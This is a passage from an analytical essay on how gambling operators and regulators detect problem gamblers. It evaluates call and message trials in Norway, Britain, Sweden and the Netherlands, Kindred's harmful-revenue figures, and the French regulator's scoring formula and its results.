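Norsk Tipping made the calls permanent after the trial and now uses a player-tracking system that classifies customers' risk to choose some of the people it calls. In the research digest The WAGER, Landauer summarises a 2026 study in which Jonsson and colleagues examined 4,752 customers the company contacted between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 57% completed a call, and nearly 44% lowered their loss limit during it. In the following 12 weeks they gambled on fewer days and lost less than in the 12 weeks before. Improvements were largest among people who had sought help themselves, new customers with high losses and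 customers the system had only recently classed as high-risk. Long-standing high-risk customers and heavy losers over 30 changed least.

This may be a case for calling early, but the study had no group that went without a call, and the same pattern would appear if the calls did nothing. A customer who has just entered the high-risk class has probably just had an unusually bad month, so the next months will tend to be better. That doesn't apply to someone who has been in the class for a year. In the Swedish comparison, there was a fall of 19% even among the people who never picked up. In a simple before-and-after study, the full 25% fall among those who did would have looked like an effect of the calls, which is about four times the difference between the groups.

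A trial under way in Norway avoids this problem. Norsk Rikstoto, which has the Norwegian monopoly on horse-race betting, runs an algorithm every day to identify high-risk gamblers. The University of Bergen's *Proactive phone calls to Norsk Rikstoto customers to reduce risky gambling* describes the design. Each week the researchers take 15 customers aged 18 to 50 whom the algorithm has flagged on at least five of the last 30 days, and randomly assign nine to a motivational call and six to no contact. They plan to include 195 people and compare the two groups' theoretical loss over the first 90 days and over days 91 to 180. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), the trial began in February 2026 and should finish on December 31, so results are not yet available.

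If the called customers cut back more than the others, the trial will provide the first good evidence from these two countries that calling people flagged by an algorithm makes them gamble less. It won't show that the algorithm was necessary, because that would require making the same number of calls to a second set of customers, chosen only because they had lost the most, and comparing the results. With only about 117 people called and 78 not, the trial could easily miss a modest effect, so a disappointing result wouldn't prove that the calls are useless. Even if the calls lead customers to stop betting on horses, they can still bet on football with Norsk Tipping.

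### What state ownership explains

Jonsson writes that Norsk Tipping "undoubtedly" loses money by calling its biggest losers, at least in the short term, and that an owner who wants such calls must be prepared to forgo the income. A government can accept that loss more easily than shareholders can, partly because it also pays for some of the damage gambling does. A monopoly also makes the calls easier to accept, since a company with few legal rivals has less reason to fear that customers it discourages will switch to a competitor.

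State ownership explains why Norsk Tipping was willing to call, and perhaps why it let researchers publish the results, but it doesn't obviously explain why the calls worked. A private company could use the same script, though its customers might trust it less. Håkansson and colleagues mention the "business vs care paradox", in which customers can't easily tell a concerned call from an attempt to keep them spending. Customers used to hearing from a VIP host would have good reason to be suspicious.

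State-owned companies also have mixed motives, because governments come to rely on the revenue. For *Of course we make money*, Newall, Whybrow and Torrance (2025) interviewed 11 employees at ten operators, nearly all state-owned. The employees described their own safer-gambling work as authentic and that of private companies as "performative". People in such jobs have an incentive to think so, and the researchers treat the interviews as evidence of how the staff see themselves. But the paper also cites research showing that private operators in Britain, which must contact customers who show risky patterns, overwhelmingly do so by e-mail, as the earlier formula predicts.

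The law can require more of private companies. Sweden's duty of care applies to every licensed operator, according to Spelinspektionen's *Guidance Duty of care*. Jonsson concludes in his thesis that such a duty must be regulated and mandatory to be effective.

The nearest commercial counterpart to the Norwegian trial appears to be a study by Playtech, which supplies software to gambling companies. Sarkar (2026), in *Real world trial*, followed 7,809 high-risk players at three brands. Staff tried to phone each player over 12 days, sent up to three messages if they couldn't get through, and then imposed a monthly loss limit on anyone they hadn't reached, which is stricter than anything in the Norwegian trial. In the five days after an intervention, players gambled on 21% fewer days and lost 45% less on each day they played. Over 15 days the reductions shrank to 17% and 36%, and 95% of the players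 had gambled again. Sarkar, Playtech's principal data scientist, compares players only with their own earlier behaviour, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Players averaged five interventions each in two years, which suggests that many were soon back on the high-risk list.

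## What operators' automated messages and published figures show

Most flagged customers get an e-mail or a pop-up, which costs the operator almost nothing, instead of a phone call. In three randomised experiments with real customers, such messages sometimes led a few more people to set a limit or take a break, but researchers detected no change in how much people gambled in any of the three. Yet Kindred Group, a large online operator, has reported that 87% of the customers its system detected went on to gamble in a healthier way. The way Kindred measured success could explain most of the difference.

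### Two trials in Britain

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Can behavioural insights be used to reduce risky play in online environments?* (2018) describes two of the experiments, one with Sky Betting and Gaming and the other with bet365.

Sky Betting and Gaming flagged customers with a model that predicted self-exclusion, then sent them three e-mails over 30 days. The first e-mail named three tools: deposit limits, self-exclusion and "cool-offs", which lock customers out for up to about a month. Its links led to a page that described the tools, so a customer who wanted one still had to go and find it. The researchers randomly assigned 12,711 flagged customers to receive either this e-mail or one of three new versions:

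- The feedback version told customers that they had spent much more time or money than most, and that only 1% of customers were getting the message.
- The easier-access version added a link that opened the site with the toolbar of protective tools on display.
- The reflection version added a question about whether the customer still felt in control.

The published effects imply that about 7% of people who got the old e-mail took up a tool within five days. Both versions with easier access raised this by 1.6 percentage points, while feedback alone made no detectable difference. Each version also had its own subject line, and more people opened the easier-access e-mail, which may have raised its uptake. But the reflection version raised uptake by just as much without being opened more often.

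The bet365 trial covered 7,564 customers whom the company had flagged for using several payment methods or playing for a long time. They saw a pop-up at their next login. The old pop-up led to a long message with hard-to-spot links to the tools. Linking the pop-up directly to the relevant tool raised uptake from about 6.7% to 12%. Telling customers how they compared with the typical player had no effect, with or without the direct link.

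Neither trial found any change in deposits, time spent gambling, logins or net winnings. The Behavioural Insights Team had not set out to change these and warns that the samples were small for detecting such changes. The extra bet365 customers who took up a tool were only 5.3% of the group, so even if they were typical spenders and all halved their deposits, average deposits would fall by less than 3%. On the same assumptions, the fall at Sky Betting and Gaming would be less than 1%. Gamblers' deposits vary so much that trials of this size would probably miss either change. The tools may therefore work for the people who take them up, but about nine in ten flagged customers did not take one up after receiving the messages.

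Everyone in both trials received some message, because the comparison was with the operator's existing wording. So the trials can't show whether sending a message is better than sending nothing.

The same report shows how much more effort operators put into selling bets. Two researchers opened accounts with six operators and bet small amounts for two weeks, and each received about 470 promotional messages. On one app, a customer could place a bet suggested in a notification in four clicks. By contrast, some operators' responsible-gambling pages explained how to find the tools without linking to them. One operator offered daily deposit limits of up to £100,000, and the researchers suspect that seeing such a figure leads people to set higher limits.

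Trials elsewhere also found low uptake. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) reviews an Australian study that sent messages about deposit limits to customers of betting sites. Of those who got a message, 0.71% set a limit, about nine times the 0.08% among those who didn't get one. Customers who set limits went on to gamble less than those who didn't, though they may already have decided to cut down. In another study in the review, prompts led more people to set limits but did not reduce gambling.

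### Svenska Spel's self-test experiment

Unlike the British trials, the experiment at Svenska Spel included customers who received no message. Jonsson and colleagues selected 12,000 online customers, half from the 30% with the highest net losses over the previous four weeks and half from the 30% just below. They randomly assigned each customer to receive an invitation to a 15-question self-test, an invitation to a five-question version, or no invitation. The invitation appeared on screen after login, with a button to dismiss it.

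About 6% of the 8,000 invited customers started the test, and 444 finished it. The result indicated no problem for 85% of those who finished and a gambling problem for only 2%, or about nine people. Over the next four weeks, invited customers' losses, days of play and minutes of play changed no differently from those of people who received nothing. Slightly more of the invited customers visited the page that shows their gambling habits, but they didn't set more limits or exclude themselves more often.

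The researchers chose these customers by their losses, not by a risk score, so most were probably fine and had no reason to change. Some of the others may not have answered honestly, since the heavier losers reported problems no more often than the lighter ones. The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Still, the experiment gives an operator little reason to believe that inviting customers to test themselves has protected them.

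The same paper has figures from ATG, a Swedish betting company whose customers completed 20,612 self-tests in the first half of 2023. Afterwards, 1.8% of them raised a limit and 1% lowered one. The researchers mention that a "no problem" result may reassure some people that they can afford to gamble more.

### Regression to the mean

In the four weeks after Svenska Spel's invitations, average net losses fell by about 15% among the heavier losers who were invited and by 16%, from 2,209 to 1,852 kronor, among those who were not. Without that comparison, Svenska Spel could easily have reported the invitations as a success. Among the lighter losers who were not invited, average net losses rose by 29%, from 319 to 413 kronor.

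This is regression to the mean, which probably also explains why the uncontacted customers in Norway lost less. For the same reason, people picked for unusually light losses tend to lose more afterwards. Luck accounts for much of the effect here, since theoretical loss, which leaves luck out, fell by only 4% among the heavier losers who received nothing.

The effect can be much larger when an operator flags people at their worst. Suppose 800 customers each lose £100 in a normal month and £500 in a bad one, and each has a one-in-eight chance of a bad month. In a typical month, about 100 of them lose £500. The operator flags these 100 but does nothing else. The next month, about 88 of them are back to £100, so 88% appear to have improved, and the flagged group's average loss has dropped from £500 to £150. The 800 customers' total loss hasn't changed, because about 88 unflagged customers have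 now had a bad month.

Real gamblers are less random than this, and someone who is losing control may have many bad months in a row. But detection systems look for sudden increases in gambling, and many of those would have faded without any intervention. To know how much of an improvement its intervention caused, an operator needs a comparison group of customers whose gambling was just as likely to decrease on its own.

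### The Dutch feedback study

A study of Nederlandse Loterij, the Dutch national lottery operator, had a control group, though it was not randomly chosen. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) examined 2,576 online customers in whom tracking software called Mentor had found signs of problem gambling. The company e-mailed 1,876 of them and phoned the other 700. For comparison, the researchers looked for customers the company had not contacted who were of the same sex and a similar age, and whose deposits and stakes over the previous 30 days were within 10% of the contacted customer's.

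Auer and Griffiths found at least one match for 1,592 contacted customers. In 62% of the e-mail cases and 66% of the phone cases, the contacted customer's deposits changed more favorably from the previous month than those of the matched customers. They assumed that the figure would be 50% if contact had no effect. They concluded that both methods work and that e-mails appear to be as effective as calls.

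One reason to doubt this is that matching on one month's spending doesn't remove regression to the mean. A customer who suddenly deposits €5,000 after months at €1,000 may be matched with someone who deposits €5,000 every month, and the first is much more likely to cut back whether or not the operator contacts them.

The 50% benchmark is also questionable. When a contacted customer had several matches, the researchers compared that person with the matches' average, which a few people who sharply increase their gambling can pull up. Suppose five customers each deposit €1,000 one month. The next month, four deposit €500 and the fifth deposits €3,000. The average is still €1,000, but four of the five are below it. So more than half of the contacted customers could fall below their matches' average even if the contact had no effect. This problem should affect the number of days gambled less,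 because that number can't exceed 30, and the study found no significant effect on that measure.

The heaviest gamblers are also largely missing from the comparison, because the company had contacted so many of them that few were left to serve as matches. Among customers who received a call, those without a match had deposited an average of €15,938 in the previous 30 days, compared with €8,265 for those with one. The study also gives no effect in euros, so doing better than the matched customers could mean a reduction of €5 or €5,000. Only 384 phoned customers had a match, which is too few to show that e-mails work as well as calls. The Norwegian trial, which did assign people at random, found that calls worked better than letters.

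### Who pays for the research

Auer worked for an Austrian company, neccton, and Griffiths for Nottingham Trent University. Griffiths has also done research with Kindred, and the company's press release *Kindred's revenue from harmful gambling 3.3 per cent in the third quarter* quotes him on its value for player protection. According to the Howard League's *Commission on Crime and Problem Gambling* (2021), Kindred also sponsors doctoral projects, and its in-house researcher was Maris Catania, whose work on self-exclusion was discussed earlier.

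Such ties are common in this field. GambleAware, a charity that relied on donations from gambling companies, commissioned the two British trials. A research council set up by Svenska Spel funded the self-test study, and Jonsson, its lead author, works for the vendor Sustainable Interaction.

The British and Swedish experiments both reported that gambling didn't change, so industry money doesn't guarantee flattering results. Control over data may matter more. Researchers need an operator's permission to run an experiment on its customers, and an operator that expects an embarrassing answer can refuse. Outsiders also can't check the Swedish or Dutch results, because the underlying data are commercially confidential.

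### Kindred's aim of zero

In February 2021 Kindred, which owned the Unibet and 32Red brands, became the first operator to report what share of its revenue came from harmful gambling. Kindred Group's announcement, *Harmful gambling and solutions* (2021), put the share at 4.3%, which the company aimed to reduce to zero by 2023.

Kindred Group's *Annual and Sustainability Report 2023* (2024) defines high-risk customers as those who have closed their account because of addiction, told the company that they have a gambling disorder, excluded themselves for six months or more, or received the highest risk rating from Kindred's detection system, PS-EDS. The company also reports how many of the customers it detects gamble more healthily after an intervention.

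| Quarter | Revenue from high-risk customers | Customers who "improved" |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2020 | 4.3% | 75.7% |
| Q4 2021 | 4.0% | 79.2% |
| Q4 2022 | 3.5% | 82.1% |
| Q4 2023 | 3.1% | 87.4% |
| Q2 2024 | 3.0% | 86.8% |

Kindred missed its target of zero by a wide margin. Its chief executive admitted in February 2023 that progress had been too slow, according to SBC News' *Kindred edging back towards sustainability target with 3.3% in Q4 2022* (2023). When the deadline came, the company titled its release *Kindred's Journey towards Zero numbers demonstrate sustainable long-term progress* and didn't mention the target. It reported that the improvement rate had risen from 64.9% to 87.4% since the third quarter of 2021. But the rate was unusually low that quarter, and it had started at 75.7%.

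Kindred was growing, so its revenue from high-risk customers didn't necessarily fall when their share of the total did. Multiplying each year's gross winnings revenue by its fourth-quarter share gives roughly £36 million for both 2022 and 2023.

Small changes in Kindred's reported share of revenue from harmful gambling are hard to interpret. The company first reported 3.3% for the end of 2022 and 3.0% for the following quarter. It then raised these figures to 3.5% and 3.3% in *Kindred reports on revenue from harmful gambling in the second quarter 2023* (2023), blaming an error in its data on self-excluded customers. The corrections were about as large as many of the quarterly changes it had reported. Kindred also said that improvements to its monitoring might affect comparisons over time and that it would not recalculate old figures.

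Even so, Kindred deserves credit for publishing its definition, reporting the figure every quarter, including when it rose, and correcting its mistakes in public. Outsiders can criticise the number in detail only because Kindred disclosed so much about it.

### How missing more people lowers the figure

The main weakness of the figure is that Kindred's own system helps decide who counts as high-risk. Let T be the true share of revenue that comes from harmed customers. Let s be the fraction of that revenue that comes from customers the operator identifies, and f the fraction of all other revenue that it wrongly labels high-risk. Then

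reported share = s·T + f·(1 − T)

Suppose T is 20%, close to the earlier estimate for Connecticut, and f is zero, meaning there are no false alarms. If the operator identifies customers who account for 15% of the harmful revenue (s = 15%), it reports a share of 3%. If its detector gets worse and s falls to 10%, the reported share drops to 2%, which looks like progress. If the detector gets much better and s rises to 45%, the operator has to report that the share has tripled to 9%. The true share is 20% in all three cases. Raising the threshold also lowers the reported share, and an operator that identified nobody would report a share of zero.

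Kindred's definition limits this problem because it includes people who exclude themselves or disclose an addiction, whatever their risk score. But it counts as safe any customer who does neither and stays below the threshold. Each figure also covers only about 90 days. If someone loses heavily for a year and then closes the account because of addiction, most of those losses fall in earlier quarters, and Kindred doesn't revise the figures for those quarters.

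In *Kindred's Journey Towards Zero* (2024), Kindred Group said it wanted to separate people who exclude themselves because of gambling problems from those who have other reasons. Catania's finding that many self-excluders had barely used their accounts supports this plan. The change might well make the reported share more accurate, but it would also lower that share without helping any customers.

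None of this shows that Kindred manipulated the number. Some of its choices would have pushed the share up, such as making the system more sensitive for young adults. But an operator looks better on this measure if it identifies fewer people, and outside checks were limited. The testing agency eCOGRA audited the data and processes behind Kindred's commitments, but Kindred said in its annual report that its sustainability information in general had no formal independent assurance. An audit could confirm that Kindred correctly added up the losses of the customers it flagged and still not show how many harmed customers it missed.

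A better check would be to give the PGSI to a random sample of customers and match their answers to their account records, as researchers have done at other operators. Kindred could then estimate how much of its revenue came from problem gamblers, including those its system had missed. Some people would refuse or answer dishonestly, but the estimate would no longer fall when the system missed more problem gamblers.

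Kindred's 3% is far below outside estimates, which range from about 20% in Connecticut to about 60% in France. Those estimates cover other markets, use different definitions and rely partly on people's memory of their spending, so they aren't directly comparable with Kindred's figure. But a detector that missed most of the harm would also produce such a gap.

Kindred Group nevertheless cited its figure in evidence to a British parliamentary committee in February 2023, to dispute the claim that operators depend on problem gamblers. It also called blanket limits disproportionate for "the 97% of customers that always gamble safely and responsibly". The 97% appears to be the share of revenue that didn't come from high-risk customers, not a share of customers, and customers who weren't flagged may still gamble unsafely. Kindred also told the committee that customers without bonuses can be more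 prone to harm than customers with them. But it blocks bonuses for some risky customers, so this could be true even if bonuses encourage harmful gambling.

### What counts as healthier gambling

Kindred's improvement rate has no comparison group. The company counts a customer as healthier if their risk score is lower in the 30 days after detection and intervention than in the 30 days before, however small the reduction. In the invented example above, 88% of customers improved even though the operator did nothing, slightly more than Kindred's 87.4%. The similarity is a coincidence, but the example shows that a high rate by itself is not evidence that the interventions work.

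Customers can also appear to improve by moving to another operator, since Kindred sees only their activity on its own sites. The rise from 76% to 87% may reflect better interventions, or it may have happened because the system began to flag more people whose gambling had increased only briefly and who would soon have cut back anyway.

Kindred could easily have tested this by delaying the automatic message for a random tenth of the customers it rated low-risk and comparing their improvement rate with that of the other low-risk customers. Svenska Spel ran its self-test experiment as part of its normal operations, without asking customers for consent but with approval from Sweden's ethics authority. Giving the highest-risk customers no help would be harder to justify, but an operator could randomly assign them to a call or a loss limit, so that everyone gets some help.

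Entain, another large operator, calls its detection system Advanced Responsibility and Care (ARC). Entain claims that ARC identifies risk with over 90% accuracy, but accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system identifies risk. The figure also doesn't show whether flagged customers gamble less afterwards.

### After the takeover

The French lottery company FDJ completed its purchase of Kindred in October 2024 (FDJ, 2024), a few months after Kindred reported its share of 3.0%. When it announced the bid, FDJ said that it and Kindred were the only gambling operators with clear objectives for reducing revenue from high-risk players. The company, now called FDJ United, reported in its annual results in February 2026 that it had finished integrating Kindred (FDJ United, 2026).

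Figures from before and after the takeover would be hard to compare even if the definition stayed the same. FDJ planned to leave every market where Kindred operated without a local licence or a clear prospect of one, and a change of markets can by itself alter the share of revenue that comes from harmful gambling. In *Kindred's revenue from harmful gambling 4.0 per cent in the fourth quarter* (2022), Kindred partly blamed its departure from the Netherlands for a rise in that share to 4.0%. A single figure for the whole group would be even harder to interpret, because FDJ expected 69% of the combined revenue to come from businesses with exclusive rights in France and Ireland. If high-risk customers supplied a smaller share of revenue there, the group's figure would be lower than Kindred's even if nothing had changed for Kindred's customers.

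## The French regulator's algorithm and the gamblers operators missed

Kindred's estimate of its revenue from harmful gambling depended on its own detection system. The French gambling regulator, the Autorité nationale des jeux (ANJ), can make its own estimate because it has the operators' records. In May 2026 it announced that its algorithm had picked out about 600,000 probable problem gamblers, nearly seven times as many as the operators had found.

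### How the regulator can score every account

A 2010 law requires online operators in France to make their customers' gambling data available to the regulator, the ANJ, according to its annual report for 2025. Operators send the ANJ a continuous record of deposits, withdrawals, bets and changes to customers' limits. The record covers sports betting, horse betting, poker and the online lottery. It also covers people who use an account to gamble with FDJ or PMU, the two companies that hold monopolies in French shops. FDJ is the lottery company that bought Kindred, and PMU runs horse betting. Online casino games are illegal in France, so they don't appear in the data.

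Unlike Forrest and McHale, the ANJ does not need permission to use the records, and it can calculate a figure for each operator as well as for the whole market.

French law also requires operators to identify customers whose gambling is "excessive or pathological", the French term for problem gambling, and to help them cut down. Operators use their own systems for this, so their counts depend partly on where they set their thresholds. Before the launch, ANJ chair Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin told Focus Gaming News that the algorithm would let operators compare their counts of problem gamblers against the regulator's standard.

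### The formula

The ANJ's *Décision n°2026-118 du 19 mai 2026* (2026) contains the whole formula. It covers six months of a customer's gambling with one operator and combines 23 indicators, which fall into five families:

| Family | Main indicators | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | number of deposits, losses, loss-chasing, sudden increases in deposits, cancelled withdrawals | 10 |
| Frequency | days with gambling, hours of the day with gambling | 1 |
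| Activity | number of bets, sudden increases in betting, types of gambling | 1 |
| Limit-setting | changes to the customer's own limits, especially increases | 1 |
| Account management | self-exclusions, number of accounts | 3 |

Each family has a score that runs roughly from 0 to 100. The ANJ then combines the five scores:

global score = (10 × finance + frequency + activity + limit-setting + 3 × account management) ÷ 10

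The threshold for excessive gambling is 24.

One of the finance indicators is loss-chasing, which the European standard left out because nobody agreed on a definition. The ANJ's solution is to look at how quickly a customer makes three deposits in a row. If h is the number of hours between the first deposit and the third, the three deposits score

2 × (1 − h ÷ 24)

or zero if h is 24 or more. Suppose a man makes a deposit at midnight and three more at 2 a.m., 5 a.m. and noon. The first three fall within five hours and score 1.58. The last three fall within ten hours and score 1.17, so his total for loss-chasing is 2.75. The deposits at 2 a.m. and 5 a.m. count twice, which means that a long run of quick deposits scores heavily.

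This definition doesn't measure losses, although a person who deposits three times in five hours has usually lost the first two deposits. It counts deposits less than five minutes apart as one if the customer hasn't gambled in between, because some people top up with several small prepaid cards.

The loss-chasing total feeds into a larger calculation:

deposit score = √(number of deposits + 2 × loss-chasing + 3 × deposits lost)

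"Deposits lost" is the customer's net loss divided by their average deposit. The ANJ doesn't know what customers earn, so it uses their average deposit as a rough guide to how much a given sum matters to them. A student who makes 60 deposits of €20 in six months and loses it all has lost 60 deposits, and so has an executive who does the same with deposits of €2,000. If neither chases losses, both have a deposit score of 15.5. Cancelled withdrawals and sudden increases in deposits then add to the finance score.

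Suppose a customer scores 20 for finance, 15 for frequency, 10 for activity, 5 for limit-setting and 10 for account management. The weighted scores are 200, 15, 10, 5 and 30. They add up to 260, so the global score is 26 and the customer is above the threshold. If the account management score were 0, the global score would be 23 and the customer would be below it. A single week of self-exclusion is enough to make this difference, since it adds about 10.6 points to the account management score.

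Finance supplies 20 of this customer's 26 points. The ANJ gave finance the largest weight partly on principle and partly because it was the best single predictor of problem gambling in the regulator's tests of the algorithm. Frequency and activity scores mostly rose and fell with the finance score and added little to it. Giving activity a low weight also keeps scores down for professional poker players and people who place many small bets.

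The formula adjusts for customers with short histories. If someone opens an account ten days before the end of the six months, the ANJ roughly doubles most of their scores, because ten days of heavy gambling would otherwise look mild next to other people's half-year totals.

Anyone with the data can reproduce and criticise this calculation, which isn't true of the systems that vendors advertise with a single accuracy figure. But the decision gives no reason for choosing 24. It also omits the higher threshold that separates "excessive" players from "clearly excessive" ones, although the ANJ wants operators to start with the second group.

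### The results for late 2025

The ANJ (2026) estimated that 600,000 players, or 8.7% of all registered players, were very likely to be problem gamblers in the second half of 2025. About 300,000 of them were such clear cases that the ANJ called it "imperative" for operators to identify them. The 600,000 generated €1.2 billion, or 60%, of all gross gaming revenue (GGR), the money operators keep after paying out winnings. If the revenue figure also covers six months, as seems likely, flagged players lost an average of about €2,000 in that time and unflagged players about €130.

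The 60% applies only to gambling through an account. France's entire gambling market brought in €14.1 billion in 2025, most of it from shops and casinos, where the ANJ usually can't tell who is playing.

Operators, meanwhile, identified 31,000 excessive gamblers in 2024 and 89,000 in 2025. The ANJ attributes the increase to improvements in their detection systems. The number of people betting or playing poker online grew by only 7.7% in 2025, and problem gambling is very unlikely to have almost tripled in a year. Most of the people whom operators newly flagged in 2025 had probably been gambling harmfully before, or would at least have met the new criteria. Operators could evidently find far more of these customers, and did so once the regulator pressed them.

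Operators flagged more gamblers, but harm did not visibly fall. The ANJ's estimates of the number of problem gamblers and their share of revenue have both risen since 2023, and the number of problem gamblers has grown faster than the number of players. These rises might have been steeper if operators had flagged nobody. In the foreword to the annual report, the chair wrote that operators had begun moving towards a model that depends less on at-risk players, but the algorithm's results suggest the opposite.

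The trend may be more reliable than the totals because the ANJ, unlike Kindred, can apply the same formula to every period. If the formula misses about the same proportion of problem gamblers each time, a rising count suggests that the actual number is rising too.

### Whether the counts are comparable

The 600,000 and 89,000 figures count different things, so the difference between them, 511,000, is not the number of problem gamblers whom operators missed. The ANJ's *Décision n° 2026-016 du 22 janvier 2026* (2026) cites a national survey that gives a third estimate.

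| Count | Number | Period | Gambling covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified by operators | 31,000 | 2024 | online |
| Identified by operators | 89,000 | 2025 | online |
| Above the ANJ's threshold | 600,000 | July to December 2025 | all gambling through an account |
| Clear cases, according to the ANJ | 300,000 | July to December 2025 | all gambling through an account |
| Excessive gamblers in the national survey | 360,000 | 2023 | all gambling by people aged 18 to 75 |

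FDJ's count for its online lottery ran from July 2024 to July 2025, according to the ANJ's *Décision n°2025-173 du 20 novembre 2025* (2025), so it barely overlaps with the ANJ's six months. FDJ also had about twice as long to find people. If other operators also counted everyone they flagged over a year or so, a fair comparison would make the gap wider.

The ANJ's total also includes people who gamble in shops through an account, whereas the ANJ describes the operators' totals as results for online gambling. This makes almost no difference for FDJ, whose customers opened only 882 shop accounts in five months during a 2025 trial in one region. PMU's account holders could matter more, but the ANJ hasn't published a separate figure for them.

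Double counting is a bigger problem. Because the formula scores each customer separately at each operator, someone who gambles heavily at three sites could appear three times among the 600,000. In 2025, 4.2 million people had 6.1 million active accounts on French betting and poker sites, an average of 1.45 each. If the same ratio held for the people flagged, the 600,000 would be about 410,000 individuals. The number could be lower still, since heavy gamblers may well have more accounts than most. The ANJ did not say in its announcement whether it had removed duplicates.

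However, the operators' total also double counts, since two operators that flag the same person each report a problem gambler. Double counting therefore does little to explain the gap between the regulator and the operators. It matters more when comparing the 600,000 with the survey, which counts each person once.

Scoring each operator separately can also lead the ANJ to miss people who spread their losses over several sites. The ANJ, unlike any single operator, has the data to add their accounts together, but if it did, operators couldn't run the same formula on their own customers.

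It is also unclear whether the operators' 89,000 gamblers are all among the ANJ's 600,000. FDJ's online system, FDJ Protect, uses 18 types of data, but the ANJ criticises it for leaving out loss-chasing, past self-exclusions and changes to limits, all of which count in the regulator's formula. The two systems will therefore classify some customers differently. The less the two groups overlap, the more of the ANJ's 600,000 the operators have missed.

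None of these differences comes close to explaining the whole gap. For the operators' 89,000 to include every problem gambler, about 85% of the ANJ's flags would have to be false alarms or duplicates. Even among the 300,000 clear cases, the figure would have to be 70%.

### How many of the 600,000 are problem gamblers

The national survey is harder to reconcile with the algorithm's count. It found 360,000 excessive gamblers in France, including people who only buy scratch cards or visit casinos. The ANJ found 600,000 without looking at anonymous gambling. Duplicates and two years of market growth explain some of the gap, and people may play down their gambling in surveys.

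The rest probably depends on where the ANJ set its threshold. The survey found another 810,000 people at moderate risk, and the ANJ's annual report says that the algorithm performs well at finding players at "moderate to high" risk, a much broader group than problem gamblers alone. SBC News' *ANJ steps up gambling harm prevention* (2026) cites a 2024 French report that classed 15.3% of sports bettors as problem gamblers. The same survey puts the share at about 3% for lottery draws and scratch cards, so 8.7% is plausible for a mix of bettors and lottery players. But French statistics on "problem" gamblers generally include people at moderate risk, so this too suggests that the 600,000 include many of them.

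The ANJ says its algorithm is not designed to measure the exact number of problem gamblers or how common problem gambling is. A hypothetical example shows how much the number of flags can differ from the number of problem gamblers. The algorithm flagged 600,000 of about 6.9 million players, or 8.7%. In the example, 5% of the 6.9 million, or 345,000, are problem gamblers, and the algorithm catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 5.5% of everyone else. It would then flag about 602,000 people, of whom 241,000 would be problem gamblers and 361,000 would not. Six in ten flags would be wrong, but operators would still have missed at least 256,000 problem gamblers, because they identified only 89,000 players.

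To find out how often the flags are right, the ANJ compared the algorithm's scores for the accounts of 1,244 online gamblers with their answers to the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) questionnaire in the summer of 2025. In its annual report, the ANJ describes the results as good and says the algorithm works equally well for different types of gambling and treats players fairly whatever their sex, age, education or occupation.

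The report gives no sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value. The ANJ said in its May decision that it would release the validation details separately. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the 40% I invented is too low or too high.

The way the test was done makes the missing figures more important. The ANJ used it both to adjust the algorithm's settings and to measure its performance, and a model nearly always does better on the people used to tune it than on new ones. The ANJ also ran the test itself, supervised by four researchers who specialise in the field. One of them, Sylvia Kairouz, co-wrote the Canadian study of what gamblers want from detection tools, but another, Jean-Michel Costes, sits on the ANJ's board.

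The ANJ has no gambling revenue to protect, so it lacks the operators' motive to set a high threshold. False alarms don't harm it, and a large count strengthens its case for stricter rules. A regulator in that position could easily set the threshold too low, and published error rates would show whether the ANJ has done so.

### Whether the formula inflates the revenue share

Finance indicators dominate the global score, and one of them is the customer's net loss. The ANJ therefore selects people partly because they lost money, then reports that they supplied most of the operators' revenue.

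Luck makes this worse. Suppose two customers with the same betting habits each deposit €50 on 40 occasions. The one who loses everything has a deposit score of 12.6, while the one who breaks even has 6.3. That gap carries over in full to the global score, where it is about a quarter of the threshold.

Selecting customers by their losses can inflate their share of revenue. As an extreme example, suppose 1,000 customers all gamble in the same way. By chance, 600 of them lose €100 each and 400 win €50 each, so the operator keeps €40,000. The losers' €60,000 is 150% of that revenue, although they gambled no differently from the winners. Forrest and McHale ranked customers by stakes to avoid this problem.

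The real effect must be much smaller, because the formula uses many other indicators and the operator's margin matters more than luck over six months of frequent betting. The formula also divides losses by the average deposit, so the ANJ isn't simply picking the people who lost the most euros. The regulator could measure the remaining bias by classifying players in one half-year and calculating their share of revenue in the next, when any unusual bad luck should have ended.

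Even if the 60% figure is unbiased, that concentration of gambling revenue is not surprising, because British operators' online revenue is similarly concentrated. Any method that picks out frequent, heavy gamblers will find a group that accounts for a large share of revenue. The ANJ has yet to release the accuracy figures needed to judge whether these gamblers are also harmed.

An older French estimate avoids the circularity because it relies on a survey. It attributed 38.3% of the whole market's 2019 revenue to problem gamblers, with 20.7% coming from excessive gamblers and the rest from those at moderate risk. The total is lower than 60%, but it includes the lottery and other gambling in shops, where problem gambling is less common than in sports betting. Even if the true share for accounts were half the ANJ's estimate, it would be ten times what Kindred reported for its own business.

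### What operators have said and what they must do by 2027

Operators have said little in public about the gap. Pollard, in *ANJ algorithm set to raise pressure on French operators*, notes that nobody gave a reason for it and quotes no operator. The ANJ had shown operators the algorithm and consulted them in 2025. The nearest thing to a reply comes from a company that the ANJ fined in July 2026. According to the ANJ's *Décision n°2026-031* (2026), the company argued that it had since improved its algorithm and enlarged its player-protection team.

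Operators can use the ANJ's algorithm or keep their own systems. But the regulator expects them to identify the 300,000 clear cases soon and to work towards identifying all 600,000. When the regulator reviews their annual plans in 2027, it will be able to compare the number of problem gamblers each operator reports with the number the algorithm finds among its customers.

An operator could satisfy that comparison without giving up much revenue by flagging enough customers who lose little and leaving the heaviest losers alone. The ANJ has partly guarded against this by instructing PMU, in its next plan, to also estimate how much of its GGR comes from the people it flags and to list what it did for customers at each level of risk. If an operator flagged only small spenders, their share of its revenue would look suspiciously low beside the ANJ's figure.

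Operators could also lower the regulator's count by encouraging larger, less frequent deposits. A customer who loses €1,200 in 60 deposits of €20 has a deposit score of 15.5, but one who loses the same amount in 12 deposits of €100 scores only 6.9. The operator would therefore have fewer customers above 24, even if they lost just as much. There is no evidence that any operator has done this, and the ANJ could spot it in the deposit records.

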